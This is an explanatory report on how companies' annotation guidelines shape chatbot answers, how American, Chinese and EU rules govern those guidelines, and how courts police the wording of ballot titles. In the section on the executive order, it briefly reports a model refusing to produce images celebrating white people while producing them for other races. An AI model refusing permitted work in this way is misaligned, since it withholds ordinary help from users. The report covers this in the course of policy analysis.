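The documented changes at Google concern the cost and speed of the work more than politics. Under the 2023 guidelines for Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, raters were to grade some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes the instruction "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one of Google's training examples, raters had to judge whether Bard had given helpful and truthful advice on the dose of a blood pressure drug.

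GlobalLogic's raters could once skip prompts far outside their expertise, such as a specialist question about cardiology. Google later required them to rate such prompts anyway, according to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. A rater who can't assess the medical content will still notice whether an answer is fluent and confident. The change probably gave Google more ratings of difficult prompts, including more of the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

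One of Google's edits touches on political speech. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation in which raters said the rules on hate speech were loosened during 2025. The model could now repeat a slur or other abuse that the user had typed, as long as it did not produce the abuse itself. Such a rule is reasonable because a model that may never repeat a slur can't translate a threatening letter that contains one or help a moderator with a complaint, but it also lets a user get the model to say almost anything by typing it first. Google said that its hate speech policy had not changed, a response similar to Apple's.

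Google also disputes that the ratings matter as much as critics suppose. It replied that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms or models. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* includes part of that reply. Apple likewise said in its statement that outside firms evaluate its models and that it trains them itself.

Even if that is true, ratings can influence which model users get. Suppose a company must choose between two finished models, and raters accept 92% of the first model's answers and 90% of the second's. A new guideline then leads raters to reject a further 5% of all the first model's answers and none of the second's. The second model now leads by 90% to 87%, so the company releases it, and users get all its other behaviors too, even though no ratings were used in training.

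### What OpenAI and Microsoft ask contractors to reward

In September 2026, 404 Media published extracts from OpenAI's and Microsoft's instructions to contractors. According to a guide for OpenAI's contractors quoted in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an excellent response should understand the user's intent, give helpful and accurate assistance, and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors first summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise several answers from ChatGPT. The documents also show contractors training the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

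These aims conflict, because warmth makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and easier to sell, but a warm answer can easily become a flattering one. The balance between them depends on how annotators interpret "appropriately", just as the InstructGPT instructions depended on how they interpreted "slightly". OpenAI had strong reasons to make its chatbot less flattering, because plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame an earlier model's flattery for users' suicides. Commercial interests can therefore also make guidelines safer. The extracts contain no political rules, and OpenAI's published reply concerns the privacy of the users whose chats contractors read.

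Microsoft's contractors compare two edits that Copilot, its AI assistant, has made to a user's picture. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) lists the criteria: whether each edit follows the user's instructions, leaves the rest of the picture alone and avoids visible flaws, as well as its overall quality. In close cases, the contractors' instructions call for relying on instinct. Cox's *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (2026) quotes them as saying, "Your gut reaction as a human viewer matters."

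None of these criteria covers whether Copilot should have made the edit at all. Many of the requests were sexual, and some involved pictures of real women. If a user asks for a shorter skirt, the criteria favour the edit that shortens it most convincingly. One contractor complained of having to focus on which model had produced "the appropriate bust size". Microsoft may well block some requests at another stage, and the leaked instructions don't show whether it trains on these particular comparisons. Microsoft told 404 Media that it uses customer data as described in its terms of use, including to improve its products, but this doesn't address the criteria.

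### Has anyone measured the effect on a model's answers?

No published study compares a commercial model trained under one of these guidelines with the same model trained under an earlier version of the guideline. Reporters had the documents but not the labels or training runs. Users can compare Grok's answers from month to month, but any difference could come from the system prompt or a new underlying model. Outsiders can't make even that comparison for Apple's edits unless they know which version of its model, if any, used the March labels.

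Annotators also don't always follow the guidelines. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that a contractor who had worked for several AI companies told 404 Media about choosing answers at random, or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. This is a single anonymous account, but it means that a leaked instruction is weak evidence of how annotators labeled the data.

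A political edit could also have an effect that a company's usual checks would miss. If 1% of a company's comparisons concern politics, and a new rule reverses a tenth of those, it changes one label in a thousand. Wu had to reverse a hundred times as many to lower his smaller reward model's accuracy by slightly less than one percentage point. Yet one in ten political labels would change, and all the changes could favour the same side. To detect this, the company would have to test political questions separately, before and after the edit, while keeping the system prompt and the rest of the training the same.

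## What do governments require of the rules used to train models?

Governments can tell developers what annotation guidelines must favour or forbid. They can also require developers to write the guidelines down and show them to someone. China does both. The US federal government sets conditions on the guidelines' content only for the models it buys, and checks compliance mainly through documents that need not include the guidelines. EU law mostly concerns documentation. Neither the United States nor the EU requires companies to publish their annotation guidelines.

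### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows agencies to buy only large language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

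The neutrality principle also forbids developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find them. This covers annotation guidelines, though it doesn't name them. xAI's instruction to look out for "woke ideology" is arguably as much an ideological judgment as an instruction to reward diversity would be. Either instruction could break the order if it were confidential but might be acceptable if the company published it. An accidental slant, from the layout of a screen or the annotators' own opinions, would not violate the principle.

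The truth-seeking principle could backfire. A model trained to acknowledge uncertainty may hedge even when the answer is clear. OpenAI's researchers suspected that such training had made InstructGPT hedge on the pumpkin question.

Each new contract must require the vendor to comply with both principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor didn't fix a violation within a reasonable time, the vendor pays to remove the model. The order applies only to federal purchases, and it advises caution about regulating the behavior of models sold to private customers. But a developer that doesn't want to train a separate model for one customer may change the version everyone uses.

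### Does the order correct a bias or impose one?

The case for the order starts with failures that are hard to defend. According to the order, one model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. If companies had already trained a political position into their models, a large customer could reasonably ask for a model without it. The order's principles also apply to political slant in either direction.

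The case against the order rests largely on its definition of DEI. The definition includes suppressing facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, which scholars debate using evidence. If a user asks why Black Americans have less wealth on average than white Americans, an objective answer might discuss past housing discrimination and the dispute over how much of the gap it still explains. An annotator who had read the order could rate that answer highly for accuracy or penalize it as ideological. The order names no right-wing dogma to avoid, so a company that wants federal contracts risks more by erring to the left than to the right. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation calls the implications for Black communities "deeply concerning" in its own *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

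Both arguments have merit because the principles are even-handed but the definition is one-sided. Much depends on whether officials apply the principles or the definition. When the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, restated the neutrality principle that December, it left out the words "such as DEI".

### What vendors must disclose

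*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from OMB to agencies, restates the principles. It lists documents agencies must request from every vendor, and others they may request if a planned use calls for more scrutiny, for example because the public will talk to the model.

| Information about the model | Must agencies request it? | Would it reveal annotation guidelines? |
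|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | No, it covers what customers may do |
| Model, system or data card | Yes | Rarely, as it usually only summarises training |
| User guides and a way to report biased answers | Yes | No |
| Training measures that affect factual accuracy | No | Possibly |
| System prompt | No | No, though it may contain similar rules |
| Methods and results of bias tests | No | No, but it might reveal their effects |

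A vendor could supply everything on the required list without telling the agency what annotators had to reward. The memo doesn't mention annotation guidelines, even among the optional items. It also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where feasible. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

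The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, spent much of 2026 turning these principles into a standard contract clause. Its June draft was stricter about unbiased AI than its earlier one, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. A coalition of contractors objected that firms reselling or operating someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

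GSA then dropped most of the contested language, including the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments", as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The final clause requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model so that it responds to factual questions and prioritises accuracy and objectivity. Because the clause covers training, it can apply to annotation guidelines, though a contractor could argue that almost any sensible guideline was a reasonable effort. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations, so formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

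The clause gives the government more influence through testing. Officials may run automated checks for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor they choose, and may suspend use of the model at any time. Somebody in government will have to write the test questions and decide which answers are ideological. That person would influence developers much as a guideline author influences annotators. BSA, a software trade group, had asked GSA to use widely available tests instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". A developer that doesn't know the standard may train its model to avoid anything an official might dislike.

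Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. A revised annotation guideline could cause such a change.

The Pentagon kept the language that GSA dropped. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a 20 October memo from the department's head of procurement policy called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied sample contract terms for enforcing the Unbiased AI Principles. Parts of the department may adapt those terms to each purchase. A developer selling the same model to two agencies in late 2026 could therefore face different wording on what counts as neutral.

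### China: political content and detailed procedures

China's central government regulates annotation guidelines directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 8 requires developers that use human annotators to give them "clear, specific, and feasible" rules, train them and spot-check their labels.

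These rules must also comply with the rest of the Measures, including Article 4, which requires upholding "Core Socialist Values". The same article prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, and requires steps to prevent discrimination based on race, faith, sex and other characteristics. A Chinese developer therefore can't write politically neutral guidelines.

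Article 19 of the Measures requires companies to explain their annotation rules to regulators during inspections. The officials must keep confidential any commercial secrets they learn, and the Measures give the public no right to see the rules. If a company refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend its service.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) contains more detailed requirements, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended national standard, not a compulsory one, as the GB/T prefix in its number (GB/T 45674) shows. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft it.

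The standard covers preference data as well as example answers. Annotation guidelines must state the aim, data format, method and measures of quality, and companies must write separate guidelines for teaching a model skills and for making it safe. Annotators must pass an exam that partly tests how well they understand the rules, and they must retrain when the rules change substantially. Nobody may both label and review in the same task. If annotators disagree, an arbitrator decides. When a company corrects a label, it must record the old and new versions, who made each, and when. The company must discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety labels fail their safety review.

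Much of this is good practice in any country. With correction records and dated rules, an investigator could trace how a change in guidelines affected labels, which outsiders can't do for Apple's edits of March 2025. But the same procedures make political rules more effective. Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed far more often when they had detailed guidelines. Exams and arbitrators should increase agreement further, whatever preferences the guidelines set.

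Most of the standard's worked examples are harmless. When a traveller asks about Beijing, the preferred answer praises the city's history and modern business district, and the rejected one recommends Nanjing instead. Other examples concern pirated software and perpetual motion machines. None shows an annotator how to handle a question about the Communist Party.

The political content comes from a companion standard on generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which recommends that safety guidelines cover all 31 risks on its list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier draft of the annotation standard as *Cybersecurity Technology*. In its introduction, CSET explains that "safety" in the draft included censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly.

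The companion standard also limits refusals. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of the listed risks, but a service may refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to produce illegal or unhealthy content. Developers therefore can't meet the target by training a model to avoid every awkward subject. CSET writes in an introduction to its English translation of the standard that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. But the standard is meant to support the registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion, so companies that need to register have a practical reason to follow it.

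### The European Union: annotation as data quality

The EU's AI Act treats annotation mainly as a question of data quality. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit, to manage their training data properly, including its annotation and labelling. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, and check for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. Annex IV requires them to describe their labelling procedures in technical documents for the authorities.

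These duties could apply to a guideline that contains a value judgment. If annotators had to mark job interviews as good when the candidate sounded confident, the developer would need to explain why confidence measures suitability and whether the rule disadvantages some groups. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027 or later.

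Chatbots usually run on what the Act calls general-purpose models, whose developers have different duties. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, they must document the training process, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model "is designed to optimise for". For a model trained with RLHF, complete documentation would explain what the annotators had to reward. But the Act doesn't require the guidelines themselves, and a company might comply with a line about helpfulness and safety. The authorities can request this documentation, while the public gets only a summary of the training content, which covers sources more than labels.

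A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 goes further for the most powerful models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a model specification, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse. This is probably the clearest European demand for the value judgments behind a model, though the company still chooses the values. But a specification can leave out exceptions and worked examples, which were the most permissive parts of Meta's leaked standards.

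### Do the new safety laws reach political guidelines?

Several American states have passed laws on the most advanced models, but these laws concern disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these risks by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. That definition covers help with biological weapons but not an instruction to treat diversity policies as controversial.

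The law's whistleblower protections are similarly limited. They cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an xAI tutor who leaked a rule about "woke ideology" could not rely on them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor might ask for annotation guidelines if a developer's framework relied on training its model to refuse questions about weapons, but would have little reason to ask for the rules on elections or immigration.

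A less prominent Californian law, AB 2013, comes closer to addressing annotation. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the types of labels used. A developer might satisfy this requirement by writing "ranked by helpfulness", without explaining what annotators had to count as helpful.

The White House accord that six AI companies have joined since September 2026 is voluntary. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could conceivably cover who may change a model's training rules, but the reported commitments don't mention annotation or political neutrality.

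### Can an American government dictate training rules?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government control of private speech, which may be one reason the federal order covers only purchases. The most relevant Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or rank users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also explained that a company makes protected expressive choices when it uses its own content standards to decide what to show in a feed, and that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

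Annotation guidelines resemble those content standards. In both cases, a company writes down which content it prefers, and people and software apply the rules on a large scale. If the analogy holds, a state could not order OpenAI or xAI to delete a guideline because of its political slant.

The analogy is weaker where the guidelines leave the choice to somebody else. The Court expressly did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, with no independent content standards. Lambert's instructions, which defined a helpful answer as whatever the annotator found more useful, are closer to such a feed than detailed rules about hate speech are. Companies whose guidelines leave annotators the least choice may therefore have the strongest claim to constitutional protection.

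In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform simply tells an AI model to remove "hateful" content and the model decides what is hateful. This question applies especially to Constitutional AI, because a company may write one sentence about what is best for humanity and leave an AI rater to work out the rest. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were.

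Governments have more freedom as customers. An agency that wants a neutral assistant for its staff can ask for one, just as it can decide what its own website should contain. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A condition stays within the contract if the vendor can comply by changing the system prompt in the government's version, but a vendor that has to retrain the model everyone uses has a better argument that the government is controlling speech it didn't pay for. GSA's clause mentions both training and configuration, so the outcome of a dispute could depend on which of them an agency demands.

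Courts apply a different test to disclosure rules. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), they have generally allowed governments to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, unless the requirement is unjustified or too burdensome. A rule requiring companies to state how many annotators they employ would probably pass.

Rules about political content are harder to call uncontroversial. California once required social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express views on contested political subjects. California later agreed not to enforce those provisions. A law that made AI companies explain what their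 annotators must treat as hateful would face the same objection. Developers would have a weaker case against a law that made them give a regulator their existing guidelines in confidence, since they would not have to say anything new or address the public. No American court appears to have ruled on either kind of requirement for a model's training instructions.

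## How does the law oversee the wording of ballot titles, and does it work?

The First Amendment makes it hard for American governments to dictate a company's training instructions, but ballot titles are mostly the government's own words, and courts have long been willing to correct them. Judges regularly catch false statements and serious omissions, sometimes within two weeks. They are less reliable at correcting titles that are accurate but slanted, because many states require them to accept any wording that isn't clearly misleading. Officials have little reason to write a fair title the first time, since the usual penalty for a slanted one is having to replace it.

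### Who writes the title?

An elected politician, or a board whose members politicians appoint or employ, usually writes the title. Many of these people have publicly taken a side on the measure. The table covers measures proposed by citizens. When a legislature sends its own measure to the voters, it can often write the title too.

| State | Who drafts the title | What makes a title unlawful, roughly | What a court can do |
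|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Secretary of state, with the attorney general's approval | It is false or clearly misleading | Block it |
| California | Attorney general | It is false or misleading | Order changes |
| Colorado | Three-member title board | It is insufficient, unfair or misleading | Return it to the board |
| Florida | The measure's sponsors | It is unclear or misleading | Keep the measure off the ballot |
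| Idaho | Attorney general | It is argumentative, prejudicial or not distinctive | Order a new one |
| Missouri | Secretary of state | It is insufficient or unfair | Rewrite it |
| Ohio | Five-member ballot board | It would mislead, deceive or defraud voters | Order a new one |
| Oregon | Attorney general | It doesn't substantially follow the rules on content | Rewrite it or return it |

Sponsors in Florida want their titles to win votes, and the state's Supreme Court can't rewrite a misleading one. In 2021 it kept a marijuana measure off the ballot because the sponsors had written in the summary that the measure "permits" adults to use the drug, which federal law would still have prohibited. They had already collected more than half a million signatures. A court with the power to edit could have added a sentence about federal law. A later measure had such a sentence in its summary, passed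 the court's review and reached voters in 2024. About 56% supported it, short of the 60% that Florida requires.

States also differ on who may sue and how quickly. Any Missouri citizen can challenge a title, but only within ten days of its official certification, a limit described in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Nicholson v. State of Missouri* (2026). Arizona's Supreme Court recently took a much narrower view of who may sue, which decided part of a case described below.

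### Colorado's board and Oregon's comments

In Colorado, representatives of the secretary of state, the attorney general and the director of the legislature's legal office set the ballot title at a public meeting before anyone collects signatures. A dissatisfied voter has seven days to ask for a rehearing and can then appeal to the state Supreme Court, which sends a faulty title back with instructions.

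The board must avoid titles that leave people unsure what a "yes" or "no" vote would do, as well as catchphrases, which are words that make a proposal attractive without explaining it. In 2000, the court objected to a title for a measure on teaching English in public schools because of its claim that children would learn the language "as rapidly and effectively as possible". Hardly anyone could oppose that aim, but voters had to decide whether the proposed method would achieve it, and the title presented the method's success as a fact.

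Colorado's constitution sets some of the wording that the board must use. The title of a tax increase has to begin with the question of whether taxes shall be increased, followed by the total in dollars per year. The figure is accurate, but Rossier's experiment on school taxes suggests that the choice of figure can greatly reduce support for a measure. Whoever wrote this rule influenced every later tax title in the state. Sponsors also have some influence, because they can file several versions of a proposal and go ahead with the one that receives the most appealing title.

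In Oregon, the attorney general publishes a draft ballot title and gives the public ten business days to comment. Voters who object to the final version can ask the state's Supreme Court to review it, but only if they commented on the draft in writing, and generally only on points they raised then. This requirement gives the attorney general a chance to fix mistakes without a lawsuit, but it also prevents anyone who first hears about the title after the comment period from challenging it.

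Oregon's format helps prevent a common fault in ballot titles, which is failing to explain the current law. The title must have a caption of up to 15 words, a summary of up to 125, and two statements of up to 25 words each. One statement describes the result of a "yes" vote and the other the result of a "no" vote, in parallel language where practicable. To describe the result of a "no" vote, the attorney general generally has to explain the current law. Pennsylvania's question about the retirement age for judges left this information out.

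### Testing the question on voters

Neither Colorado nor Oregon requires anyone to check whether ordinary voters understand a ballot title. The United Kingdom comes closer, with a law from 2000 that requires the Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, to publish its view on whether a proposed referendum question is intelligible. The Commission tests the question in interviews and group discussions with members of the public, and consults campaigners and plain-language experts. Parliament then decides whether to take its advice.

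For the 2016 referendum on the European Union, the government first proposed the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no. People in the Commission's tests understood it, but some of them, and some campaigners, thought it favoured staying because it mentioned only that option and gave its supporters the word "yes". In September 2015 the Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing yes and no with answers that named the two outcomes. The government agreed, and Parliament adopted the new question.

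The Commission itself had suggested the yes-or-no version two years earlier, as one of two replacements for a draft that left some people unsure whether the country was already a member. A question can therefore do well in one round of testing and seem biased in the next, when people are looking for a different fault.

These tests are good at finding confusion, but they don't measure a wording effect. Measuring one would take a split-sample experiment with thousands of people, because even a small effect can matter. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, so Remain would have won if two in every hundred voters had switched from Leave to Remain. Interviews with a modest number of people can't detect an effect of that size.

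### The Missouri abortion amendment

In November 2024, Missouri voters added a right to "reproductive freedom" to the state constitution. The right protected abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb. Six months later, the Republican-led legislature proposed an amendment to repeal that right. The amendment would allow abortion only in medical emergencies, for fetal anomalies, and in cases of rape or incest up to twelve weeks of pregnancy. It would also ban gender transition treatment for minors.

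The legislature wrote its own summary of the proposal in six bullet points, none of which mentioned that the measure would repeal anything. Anna Fitz-James, a doctor who had submitted the original petition for the abortion right, sued on 2 July 2025. The case ended in December, when the Missouri Court of Appeals replaced the summary with its own (*Fitz-James v. Hoskins*, 2025).

| Subject | Legislature's draft | Secretary's first revision | Secretary's second revision | Court's text |
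|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right approved in 2024 | Not mentioned | "Amend Article I, section 36" | "Repeal Article I, section 36" | Repeal of "reproductive healthcare rights, including abortion through fetal viability" |
| When abortion is allowed | Emergencies, anomalies, rape, incest | Same | Same | Same, with the twelve-week limit for rape and incest |
| Care for miscarriages and emergencies | "Guarantee access" | "Guarantee women's medical care" | Same | Removed |
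| Safety | "Ensure women's safety during abortions" | Same | Same | "Allow legislation regulating abortion" |
| Parental consent | Ensured | Same | Same | Same |
| Accurate information from physicians | Required | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Treatment of minors | "Protect children from gender transition" | "Prohibit sex-change procedures for children" | Same | "Prohibit gender transition procedures for minors" |

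Daniel Green, the trial judge, rejected the legislature's draft on 19 September because it didn't alert voters that they would be eliminating a provision they had just approved. The Republican secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, then submitted a version that mentioned the provision by number but described the measure as amending it. Green returned that too. Hoskins' second revision changed little more than "amend" to "repeal", and Green approved it.

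Few voters know what Article I, section 36 is. KCUR's *Missouri ballot measure to overturn abortion rights gets a rewrite* reports that Fitz-James appealed on this and other points, while Hoskins' lawyers argued that a summary only had to be sufficient, not perfect. The three appeals judges found fault with every disputed bullet point.

### What "insufficient and unfair" means

Under Missouri law, a ballot summary must be true and impartial, and "neither intentionally argumentative nor likely to create prejudice". A court can replace a summary if the person suing proves that it is insufficient or unfair. The appeals court defined "insufficient" as inadequate, and "unfair" as marked by injustice, partiality or deception. "Insufficient" fits a summary that leaves something out and "unfair" fits one that suggests something untrue, but the judges often applied both words to the same fault.

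One of the faults was in a true statement, that the measure would allow abortion after rape. The constitution already allowed it, without the twelve-week limit, so a voter who wanted to protect access could have read the summary and voted for the measure by mistake. The point about care for miscarriages had the same problem. The court had objected to this kind of wording in 2020, when it rewrote the legislature's summary of a redistricting amendment partly because the summary presented criteria already in the constitution as new.

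The judges also objected to two verbs. "Ensure" implied that the measure would make women safe, when it only allowed the legislature to pass safety laws. "Guarantee" implied that the state would provide care, when the measure would only bar the state from interfering with access to care. The judges found that "sex-change" covered fewer treatments than the measure would ban, and replaced it with the measure's own term. They also moved the repeal to the top of the list, as Fitz-James had asked.

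The judges gave her only part of what she asked for. She wanted "eliminate" instead of "repeal", which she thought was a lawyer's word, but they kept "repeal" because it was accurate. They also rejected her argument that the measure illegally combined two subjects.

The court's own summary is also open to criticism. KCUR notes that Missouri already banned gender transition care for minors, yet the summary lists the ban without mentioning this, even though the judges had just objected to presenting existing protections as new. It also omits that putting the ban in the constitution would make it harder to undo. It keeps the word "ensure" for parental consent, although the measure had an exception for emergencies and would have let lawmakers allow a minor to consent with a court order. The summary was limited to fifty words, not counting articles, so any version would have left out something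 that mattered to someone.

Voters rejected the amendment in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Missouri voters reject anti-abortion rights amendment, reaffirming 'reproductive freedom'* (2026). We can't conclude that the court's wording decided the result. Missourians had approved the right only two years earlier, both sides had eleven months to campaign after the ruling, and there was no vote under the old summary to compare with. Voters can also approve a measure after a court rewrites its title, as they narrowly did with the 2020 redistricting amendment.

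### Three chances for the secretary

Green sent the summary back twice because of a law that Missouri passed in 2025. Before then, a judge who found a summary unfair could write a better one immediately. Under the new law, the trial judge first had to give the secretary of state up to three chances to revise it.

Republican lawmakers passed the law partly in response to the campaign for a right to abortion, according to KCUR's *Missouri Supreme Court strikes down law on ballot language* (2026). During that campaign, Hoskins' predecessor, Jay Ashcroft, had written that the proposals would allow "dangerous, unregulated, and unrestricted abortions, from conception to live birth". Every version of the proposal allowed some regulation, so the courts rewrote his summaries. Ashcroft's wording was frightening and Hoskins' was reassuring, but both favoured the side that opposed abortion.

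A reasonable argument for the law is that voters can remove a secretary of state who writes badly, and that a judge who finds a fault in a text isn't necessarily the best person to fix it. If a secretary acts in good faith, one round of correction should be enough.

Otherwise, as the Fitz-James case shows, an official with three attempts can give up one word at a time and end up with the most favourable wording the judge will accept. Delay also helps whoever likes the existing text. In Missouri, a challenge normally lapses if the courts haven't decided it, including any appeals, within 180 days. The appeals judges heard the Fitz-James case after 154 days. Hoskins' lawyers wanted them to return the summary for a third revision, but the judges held that the rule on revisions applied only in the trial court and that another round could not be finished in time.

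Missouri's Supreme Court struck down the whole law in January 2026 because lawmakers had added an unrelated power for the attorney general to appeal certain court orders, and the state's constitution forbids changing a bill's original purpose. The court did not reject the three-revision rule itself, so the legislature could pass it again in a separate bill. The ruling also removed a provision that would have helped citizens by letting sponsors keep signatures gathered under a title that a court later changed.

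### Arizona in August 2026

Arizona is a useful test because both parties wrote official text for the same election. The secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, and the attorney general, both Democrats, were responsible for the titles. A Republican-controlled council of legislators wrote the explanations in a brochure that goes to all 4.3 million registered voters.

The Republicans lost a case over Proposition 212, a citizens' initiative to limit the state's school voucher programme, which pays for private education. The council wrote that the initiative would allow its sponsors to sue families that broke the new rules. On 13 August the state's Supreme Court unanimously ordered this explanation removed, calling it "argumentative, speculative, and non-neutral", according to *Arizona Supreme Court rejects GOP-written Prop. 212 explanation* (Riley and Fischer, 2026). The court thought the initiative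 more likely allowed its sponsors only to go to court to enforce or defend the initiative itself.

Fontes had lost a case six days earlier over the title of Proposition 145, a Republican measure to protect the voucher money of military families. The measure would also have cancelled Proposition 212 if voters passed both, and Fontes began the title with this fact. In *Petersen v. Fontes* (2026), Judge David McDowell of Maricopa County Superior Court barred the title because the statute calls for a description of the change to "existing law", and Proposition 212 was not yet a law.

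McDowell considered it laudable to tell voters that one measure would cancel the other, but thought only the legislature could change the statute. The decision follows the statute but is unhelpful to voters, because someone who supported both measures would probably have wanted to know this. A legal test for wording can therefore exclude a relevant fact even when nobody has shown it to be false.

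Neither ruling affected a vote, because the state's Supreme Court removed both measures from the ballot on 18 August (Ballotpedia, *Arizona courts block two conflicting school choice-related ballot measures*, 2026). The court removed Proposition 212 because of problems with its signatures.

The next day, Fontes won a case over his title for Proposition 144. Republican lawmakers had proposed the measure, which would have changed several election rules and written into the constitution that only citizens may vote. Fontes' title left out the citizenship provisions but warned that the measure "may make it harder to challenge election laws", and supporters sued over both choices. Fischer (2026), in *Court OKs ballot language on election law initiative*, reports that the justices unanimously allowed the warning.

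Striking out the legislators' prediction about lawsuits and keeping Fontes' prediction about election laws can be reconciled, because the two texts fall under different rules. The brochure must contain an impartial analysis, while the secretary has some freedom to decide what voters need to know, as long as the title isn't false or clearly misleading. The legislators had also presented one doubtful reading of the initiative as its effect, whereas Fontes qualified his prediction with "may".

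Most of the justices concluded that the challengers had no right to sue because the title did not harm them personally and immediately, so they did not decide whether Fontes should have mentioned the citizenship provisions. Two dissenters thought that any citizen and voter had enough at stake to sue, and would have ordered a new title. Under the majority's approach, it may be hard to find anyone who can sue over a slanted title, because every voter reads the same title and none is harmed more than the others.

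Arizona's courts had also deferred to Republican authors. In 2012 a temporary one-cent-per-dollar sales tax was about to expire, and Proposition 204 would have kept a tax of the same size permanently. The Republican secretary of state described the measure as a tax increase. Supporters objected that people would pay no more than they already did. The Arizona Supreme Court (2013) allowed the description, which was accurate if the measure was compared with the law after the temporary tax expired. Missouri's judges might have wanted the title to mention the current tax.

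In 2024, abortion-rights campaigners sued over the legislators' use of "unborn human being" in the brochure. A trial judge agreed with them, but the state's highest court reversed his decision and explained why the following year in *Arizona for Abortion Access v. Montenegro* (2025). Voters passed the measure anyway, with more than 61% in favour.

### One word, two states

Ohio's courts can reject a ballot text only if it would "mislead, deceive, or defraud" voters. In 2024, a citizens' group proposed to end gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour a party) by taking the job of drawing districts away from politicians. Ohio's Republican-led ballot board wrote in the ballot text that the proposal would require gerrymandering.

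The state's Supreme Court ordered minor corrections but upheld this claim by four votes to three. The proposal would have made the commission roughly match each party's share of seats to its share of votes. The majority reasoned that drawing boundaries with the parties in mind fits some definitions of the word. About 54% of voters rejected the measure.

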